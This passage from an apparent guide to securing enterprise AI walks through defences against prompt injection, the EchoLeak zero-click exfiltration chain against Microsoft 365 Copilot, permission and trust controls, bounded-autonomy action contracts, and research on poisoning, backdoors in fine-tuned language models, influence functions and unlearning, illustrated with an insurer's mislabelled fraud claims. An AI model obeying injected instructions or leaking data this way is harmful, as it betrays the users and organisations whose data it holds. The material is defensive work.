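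Developers can help a model distinguish outside text from instructions. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it, and then tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work but can't guarantee that it fails. The same is true of classifiers that look for injections. If a classifier misses 1% of injections and an attacker sends 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming that the misses are independent.

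A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. For example, if the software can't send data to an outside address, no instruction in a letter can make it do so. Separate Microsoft guidance recommends assuming that prompt injection is inevitable and designing systems to contain it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw that let an outsider steal this material by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack began when they later asked Copilot a question and the retriever picked the attacker's email as relevant.

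Several safeguards failed one after another:

- Copilot placed text from an outsider in the same input as confidential company data, and the model followed the outsider's instructions about that data.
- A classifier that should have caught the injection missed it, because the email read like a message to its human recipient.
- A filter that removed outside links from answers didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
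- The employee's browser loaded images in the answer automatically, and the address of an image could carry stolen data.
- Copilot's page could load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request.

Most of these are familiar weaknesses of web software. Fixing the last two would have prevented the zero-click theft, even if the model had followed every instruction in the email.

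Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. They describe changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, and options reportedly added to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make data harder to steal, but they don't enable the model to tell an outsider's instructions from an employee's. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to protect themselves during those months. Ravia's company sold protection against such attacks, but customers of any hosted assistant depend on the supplier in the same way.

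Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

EchoLeak may be the first known attack to use prompt injection to extract data from a working AI product without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first with or without a click, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and put it in a link for the user to click. Willison writes in his commentary *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that a dozen products had already had similar flaws, which he attributes to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an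 attacker's text and a way to send data out.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot. The record classifies it as command injection, the same general class as EchoLeak, but doesn't specify whether prompt injection caused it.

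### Access rights at search time

The retriever should search only documents that the user is allowed to open. If it instead searches everything and removes forbidden documents after ranking, the answers get worse. For example, if a user may open 30% of the documents that match a question, on average only 1.5 of the top five will remain, and 17% of the time none will. Leaving the forbidden documents in and telling the model to keep them secret is even worse, because a prompt injection can override that instruction.

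Checking rights before the search has several weaknesses:

- Many systems copy permissions into the search index. If the copy updates once a day, someone who loses access in the morning can still get answers from the documents until night.
- A file that its owner shared with the whole company by mistake becomes much easier to find. Before, somebody had to know where it was, and now a question on the subject brings it up.
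- Saved answers and memories may contain restricted facts. They need the same restrictions as the documents they came from.
- The check has no effect on records that the model memorised during training.

It also wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak, since the employee who asked the question was entitled to read the stolen material. It would only have limited the theft to what that employee could open. Microsoft also lets customers label certain files so that Copilot won't summarise them, even for people who may read them. But Copilot then can't help with the company's most sensitive work.

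### Trust labels and write access

Ravia traces EchoLeak to an external email that could direct how internal data was used. The insurer can reduce this risk by labelling every text with its source when it arrives, for example as an official procedure, a staff note or a claimant's letter. If the label is given only to the model, this method is a form of Spotlighting and its protection is just as uncertain. The protection is stronger if ordinary software acts on the label. For instance, once a claimant's letter enters the model's input, the software could block external links and any tool that sends messages until the task ends.

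This rule would suit the staff assistant, which rarely needs to send anything. The payments agent reads a claimant's letter in every task, so the rule would block all its payments. The insurer could instead use one model to read the letter and return only a few fixed fields, such as the date, the amount and the type of damage. A second model would decide what to do without seeing the letter. An instruction hidden in the letter wouldn't fit into a date or amount field, but a false amount could still get through. The second model would also lose useful details, such as a customer's explanation of why two invoices differ.

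Trust labels are easily lost. When the agent summarises a letter in the claim record, the next program to read the summary can't distinguish it from the company's own data. The software should give any text a model writes the lowest trust level found in the model's input. If most of a company's tasks involve some outside text, most of its records would soon have a low trust level, and staff would need a way to raise it after checking them.

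Restricting who can write to the document store and the agent's memory is simpler. Most of the insurer's staff can edit the document store, but perhaps only ten people need to edit official procedures. The insurer could let the agent save notes to memory about a single claim, delete those notes when the claim closes, and require a person to approve any note that applies to all claims. This prevents one claimant's letter from affecting another claimant's payment, unless a busy approver lets a plausible false note through. The agent will also learn more slowly from experience.

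### Limits on what an agent may do

Because these controls can all fail, the software that carries out actions needs limits too. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that many risks from retrieval and tools come from how these systems are built, which limits what policies alone can achieve. A limit enforced by software works whether the model has read a false document, followed an injected instruction or acted on a backdoor planted in pretraining.

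Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe a detailed design of this kind, which they built into a working system for managing customer records. The model can't touch the database. It can only propose actions from a published list, and each action has a typed contract, which defines the information the action needs, who may use it, how to check it and which part of the application performs it. A proposal goes through the following stages:

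1. The software works out which actions the current user may perform and shows the model only those. If a permission check produces an error, it leaves the action out.
2. When the model proposes an action, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing information and applies the same validation rules as the forms that people fill in.
3. If a name matches several customers, the software returns the list and asks which one the user means.
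4. For sensitive actions or actions with several steps, it shows the plan to a person and waits for approval.
5. The application carries out the action through its normal services, which apply their own checks.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks with all the controls on, then ran them again without the permission filter, the validation and the approvals. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the model because it was cheap and relatively weak.

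| | Controls on | Three controls off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Wrong changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed a person's help | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time for a routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

In both wrong changes, the model picked the wrong customer. The user had permission and the data was in the right format, so the changes passed the application's own checks. The controls also helped the model finish more tasks. When information was missing, the validation step listed the missing fields and the model requested them. Without that step, the model got a general error and guessed.

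The evidence is thin. Each task ran once, and zero wrong changes in 25 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level. If the controls had made no difference, both errors would have occurred in the group without them about a quarter of the time. Sohail and Haider argue that some controls don't need statistical evidence, because a model can't use an action that the software has removed. This is reasonable for the permission filter, provided the code is correct, but the check for ambiguous names caught only three of four cases. Sohail and Haider also designed both the system and the tasks, and tested only one application, with six actions.

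More importantly for security, the tasks tested honest mistakes by the model and contained no injected text. An injection would look for a harmful action that the contract allows. At the insurer, this could be a payment below the limit, in the right format, to the wrong person. A contract for payments should therefore require at least that:

- the claim is open and unpaid
- the bank account matches one that the customer registered before making the claim
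- the payment is below the limit for one payment, and the day's total is below a second limit
- a person approves anything else, with the original letter and invoice on the screen instead of the agent's summary.

Such a check can fail if the bank account number is one of the fields that the agent fills in. An injection can then make the agent enter the attacker's number and pay that account, and the payment will match the record. The software has to compare payments with data that the agent can't write.

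Limits also make it possible to calculate the worst case. If the agent may release up to 50 payments a day of at most $300 each, an attacker can take up to $15,000 a day. The insurer reconciles its payments monthly, so the loss could reach $450,000 before anyone noticed. Reconciling daily would require more work, but it would reduce that to about $15,000 without any change to the agent.

### Output that returns as training data

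Model output often ends up in company records, where other models read it. Suppose the false document about windscreen invoices ranks among the five retrieved, and the assistant repeats its claim. Staff ask about such invoices 20 times a week and save one answer in ten as a note in the document store. After two weeks, four notes repeat the claim, and together with the original they can fill all five places, so deleting the original would no longer correct the answer.

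The notes can also end up in the next model's training data. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that organisations often keep their knowledge bases for future retraining. If the insurer fine-tunes its assistant on the store a year later, the false rule will enter the weights, where nobody can simply delete it. The payments agent's entries reach a model much sooner, because the fraud classifier trains on them every night.

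The insurer should label model-written text when saving it and record the model version and input documents. Retrieval can then rank this text below the original sources, and the insurer can exclude it from training until a person has checked it against the letter, the invoice or the official procedure. Asking the assistant whether the note is right would not verify it, because the assistant might retrieve the same note. For the fraud classifier, the simplest rule is to treat agent-filled fields as blank until someone confirms them. The classifier would lose some accuracy on new claims, and confirming the fields would take staff time that the agent was meant to save.

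The mark also disappears when someone pastes an answer into a new document or retypes it. A rule against copying would be hard to enforce. A button in the assistant that saves an answer with its mark and sources would probably work better, as long as it is quicker than copying by hand.

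## Finding the cause and repairing the system

When a control fails, someone may notice a symptom long before anyone knows the cause. Suppose an investigator at the insurer realises that she hasn't seen a claim from a certain repair shop for six weeks, although the fraud classifier used to flag nearly everything the shop sent. The insurer needs a procedure for that day:

1. Contain the problem. Stop further training, switch off automatic actions that depend on the model, and send the affected cases to people. Copy the weights, training data, document store and logs first, because a repair can destroy the evidence.
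2. Decide whether the cause is drift, an error or an attack.
3. Trace the behaviour to particular records or documents.
4. Repair the data, then the model.
5. Verify the repair on the cases that went wrong, on similar cases and on a general test. Then review the decisions the faulty model made.

Containment shouldn't wait for the second step, since every day of delay adds decisions to review. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* advises companies to plan how they would isolate affected datasets. The plan should name someone with the authority to switch the model off.

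### Drift, error or attack

Data drift occurs when the data a working model receives changes, without an attacker's involvement, so that the model's training data no longer represents it well. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners lists three causes. The format of a field can change, for example from miles to kilometres. Something new can appear, such as an unfamiliar type of malware. The context can also change, as when a merger gives staff new access patterns that a security model wrongly classifies as an intrusion.

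The agencies advise operators to monitor inputs and outputs, and to compare the distribution of current data with that of the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, is

$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where p_i is the share of training records in category i and q_i is the share of recent records. It is zero when the shares are equal. Many teams investigate above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a large shift, though both thresholds are only conventions.

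If a hailstorm raises windscreen claims from 10% to 30% of the total, the index is 0.27. If one repair shop submits sixty of the 6,000 claims in a month, its share rises from 0.04% to 1%, but the index is only 0.03, even if the insurer tracks that shop separately. The monitor therefore raises an alarm for the hailstorm but not for the sixty falsely labelled claims. It also checks only the inputs, and the fault in those claims is in their labels.

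An abrupt change is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of an attacker. The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but their own examples don't fit it. A change of units happens overnight, and a merger can alter access patterns in a day. The agencies reason that attackers often want quick and significant effects. That is plausible for an attack meant to make a model useless, but most attacks measured in research leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The guidance includes no measurements to support the rule.

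Other signs are more useful, although none is conclusive:

| Sign | Drift | Error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the changed records | Many unrelated contributors | Everyone whose data passed through one faulty step | A few accounts, or accounts with something in common |
| What happened at the same time | A storm, a price rise, a new product | A software release or a new labelling rule | Often nothing, or a new account or permission |
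| Whether independent records agree | Yes | Yes, once someone corrects the fault | Often not, for example no parts were bought for a repair |
| Who gains | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Usually someone identifiable |

Mistaking poisoning for drift can make the problem worse. The agencies recommend regular retraining on the latest data to correct drift, but if the cause is poisoning, retraining this way trains the next model on the poisoned data too.

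### Tracing behaviour to its source

The team should first check whether the fault is in the model's weights or its input. For an assistant, this means asking the same question again with the same documents, then without them. If the wrong answer disappears in the second run, a document or saved note is the likely cause. For a classifier, the team can run the same claims through older versions and find the first one that gets them wrong. Both tests require the company to have kept the inputs and the old versions.

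Provenance records then narrow the search to the data that changed between the last good version and the first bad one. If 16 sources are new, the team can retrain without half of them, check whether the fault persists, and repeat, halving the number of possible causes each time. Sixteen sources take four rounds, which means four nights for the insurer's classifier.

Halving the set of suspect sources works only if a single source is responsible. If two sources each contain enough poison, removing just one of them won't fix the model. The team can instead start from the last good dataset and add one new source at a time. It should also train on the unchanged dataset several times to see how much results vary by chance. None of this is practical for pretraining a large language model, where a single training run could take months.

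### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without an example, but without doing the retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla \ell(\theta, z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

where z is a training example and z′ is the output to explain. Without H, this is the product of two gradients from the account of training at the start. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse turns a change in slope into an estimate of how far the weights would move before the loss reached a new minimum. A positive result means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z helped teach the model that output. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the size of the effect.

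With the sixty false labels, 30 of the repair shop's 100 claims are labelled "fraudulent", so the classifier's estimate is 30%. The formula predicts that removing one claim labelled "honest" would raise this by 0.30 percentage points. The actual increase is almost the same, since 30/99 is 30.3%.

Adding up sixty such predictions gives 48%, still below the alarm threshold, whereas retraining without the sixty claims gives 75%. The sum is too low because each prediction assumes that the other 59 claims stay in the data. The shop's ten honest claims also get the same score as the sixty false ones, because they push the estimate in the same direction by the same amount. Influence therefore narrows 100,000 claims to 70 worth checking, and someone still has to check those 70 to separate the false claims from the honest ones.

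The estimates are rougher for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true. H is also too large to invert for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

### Whether influence estimates find poison

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on language models they pretrained themselves, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew which data had taught it. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one grammatical pattern contained that pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35%. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. They warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame. The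 models were small and the experiment included no poisoned data, but it suggests that a high score does not prove that a training example caused the behaviour.

Results are better for deliberate poison in fine-tuning data, provided the defender measures the model's behaviour in the right way. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on science questions. They had poisoned some of the questions so that a trigger in a particular context led to a wrong answer. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time. The table shows what share of the highest-ranked 5% of the data was actually poisoned, for two methods and four ways of measuring the model's behaviour.

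| What the method tried to explain | Gradient product at the end of training | Gradient products added up over training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 11% | 57% |
| Loss on the explanation only | 9% | 12% |
| Score of the wrong answer | 32% | 95% |
| Lead of the wrong answer over the next best | 25% | 90% |

Random selection gave 11%, which suggests that about a tenth of the examples were poisoned. With the best combination, removing the top 10% of examples cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, although perhaps a fifth of the poison was still in the data. The defender had to know the wrong answer and the circumstances that produced it. A company investigating a complaint may know both, but a company screening new data won't. The usual measure, the loss on the whole response, would have produced a much worse list.

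Li and colleagues also tested wrong labels, which are closer to the insurer's problem. They gave 20% of the images in a standard collection a random wrong label and used 5,000 images with verified labels as a reference. In the best case, 83% of the images in the highest-ranked tenth were mislabelled. Random errors are scattered across every class, but the insurer's are all in one small group, so the reference set would have to include correctly labelled claims from that shop.

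Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors by computing gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. The team had first tested whether the method could separate insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned, from similar secure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another (chance is 50%).

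*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. A team should therefore treat a ranking of training examples by estimated influence as a list of possible causes, and check them by retraining the model without those examples if feasible.

### Five ways to repair a system

| Repair | What it requires | Time | What it can leave behind |
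|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a document from a store | The document's identity | Minutes | Copies in notes, memory, saved answers and training data |
| Restore an earlier model | A saved version from before the bad data | Minutes | The bad data itself, ready for the next training run |
| Continue training on clean data | Data the team trusts | Hours or days | Poison aimed at a few cases, which clean data may not contradict |
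| Unlearn the bad records | A list of those records | A fraction of a training run | Some or most of the poison's effect |
| Retrain without the bad records | The same list, and the rest of the data | One night for a small classifier, possibly months for a large language model | Poison that nobody identified |

Restoring an earlier model stops the harm faster than retraining, but the earlier model has not been trained on recent data and may miss new kinds of fraud. Retraining requires the team to know which records are bad. A team that can do both should restore first and retrain once it has cleaned the data. If the data was poisoned before the oldest saved model was trained, only retraining will help.

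For a fine-tuned language model, the team can return to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. If the base model itself is poisoned, the practical choice is to switch to a different one.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. It would be very useful for models that are too expensive to retrain. One simple method reverses the usual update, changing the weights to raise the loss on the bad examples.

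Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods using an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. The conditions were generous, since each method had every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

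Continuing to train on the clean data worked well when the poison had lowered overall accuracy. One attack with 1,250 poisoned images cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and ten more passes through the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But this method typically failed against poison aimed at particular cases. Some of the other methods left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

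Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing the change takes more steps. The second is that they move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further clean training does little to reverse the change. The evidence for both comes from much simpler models. The second explanation is consistent with backdoors surviving clean training that never contradicts them.

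Most of the methods appeared successful when judged by membership inference, a common test of unlearning. A team should instead test whether the harmful behaviour has gone.

Later work is more encouraging, but it hasn't overturned this result. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the owner had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. One method kept an image classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 flipped labels, but not when unlearning 5,000. *RapidUn* (2025), which studied language models, also assumed that the defender knew every poisoned example, and paired each one with a clean replacement.

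*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports the most hopeful figures, for models that summarise text. The researchers flagged suspect examples by combining influence scores with checks for hostile tone, factual errors and similar faults, and 85–92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Reversing the updates from those examples recovered 85.3% of normal behaviour on average, using a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. Recovery fell to 78–82% against attackers who knew about the defence.

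These are the developers' own results, for one task. Poison made up 2.5% to 50% of their data, far more than the 0.06% made up by the repair shop's false claims. The method also relies on poisoned examples having unusually high influence and on the team knowing which faults to check for. It may suit a company that can't retrain and can accept a partial repair.

An incomplete list of poisoned examples is a problem for every repair method, including retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger from the poison that wasn't identified. Li and colleagues had more success after finding about 80% of their poison, so the share a team must find seems to depend on the attack.

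Selective synaptic dampening, an older method that weakens the weights most important to the poisoned examples, removed one simple backdoor when only 10% of those examples were known. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning may therefore remove simple backdoors even when the list of poisoned examples is too incomplete for retraining to work.

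### The insurer's sixty claims

Suppose the insurer has moved its fraud classifier from nightly to monthly retraining. It pays small claims without investigation and still records them, like all uninvestigated claims, as honest. The investigator's question about the missing claims leads to this history:

| Weeks ago | Event | Estimated chance of fraud for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Version 14 trains on the shop's 40 investigated claims | 75% |
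| 8 | Sixty small claims enter with the label "honest" | 75% |
| 6 | Version 15 trains and goes live | 30% |
| 2 | Version 16 trains, with 16 more claims that version 15 let through | 26% |
| 0 | The investigator asks; 24 larger claims have now gone through | 26% |

Deleting only the 60 claims and retraining would not repair the model, because the 24 larger claims were also labelled "honest" by default when nobody investigated them. The training data would then contain 30 fraudulent claims out of 64, and the new model would estimate a 47% chance of fraud, just below the alarm threshold. To get back to 75%, the insurer has to remove all 84 default labels. The team must therefore look for bad labels that the faulty model produced as well as those that caused the fault.

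The insurer can act before it knows whether the shop meant to influence the classifier or only wanted the money. If the invoices turn out to be false, the insurer should also look for other shops with the same owner or bank account. In either case, it should stop treating uninvestigated claims as honest.

The insurer's best option is to restore version 14 the same day, since it predates the sixty claims, and to hold any unpaid claims from the shop. That night, it can train version 17 on current data with the 84 labels left blank. This keeps what the model has learned from other shops' claims over the past ten weeks. Unlearning would save most of one night's computing but might leave part of the fault in place, so it isn't worth considering here.

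Before version 17 goes live, the team should check that it flags the shop and remains accurate for each large shop when tested on investigated claims. The team should also remove the default labels from the test data. Once investigators have examined the 84 claims, their verdicts can replace the blanks.

Repairing the model doesn't change the decisions that versions 15 and 16 made on the roughly 9,000 claims they scored in six weeks. The insurer should score all of these again with version 17 and send an investigator every claim that the new model flags and the old ones passed. The 24 larger claims averaged $1,500 and cost $36,000 in total. If the shop's earlier fraud rate held, about 18 of them, worth $27,000, would be fraudulent. A new score isn't proof of fraud, so the insurer shouldn't demand money back because of the score alone. It should also look for honest customers whose payments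 the faulty versions delayed.

How much of this is possible depends on what the insurer kept:

| Task | With signed dataset versions and saved models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find what changed | Compare the data behind versions 14 and 15, then count new labels by shop | Search by entry date, which misses changes to older labels |
| Separate default labels from investigators' verdicts | Read who or what set each label | Impossible if the database says only "honest" |
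| Restore a good model | Load version 14 and check its training data | Send claims to people until a new model is ready |
| Reverse altered labels | Copy the old values back | Investigate again, if the evidence still exists |
| Review past decisions | Repeat them with the inputs and scores from that time | Work from payment records, which may lack the scores |

Without a record of who set each label, the insurer would have to reinvestigate all 94 of the shop's claims marked honest, including the ten that an investigator had already cleared. It also couldn't rule out that someone had changed labels for other shops before version 14, in which case the model it wanted to restore would be faulty too.
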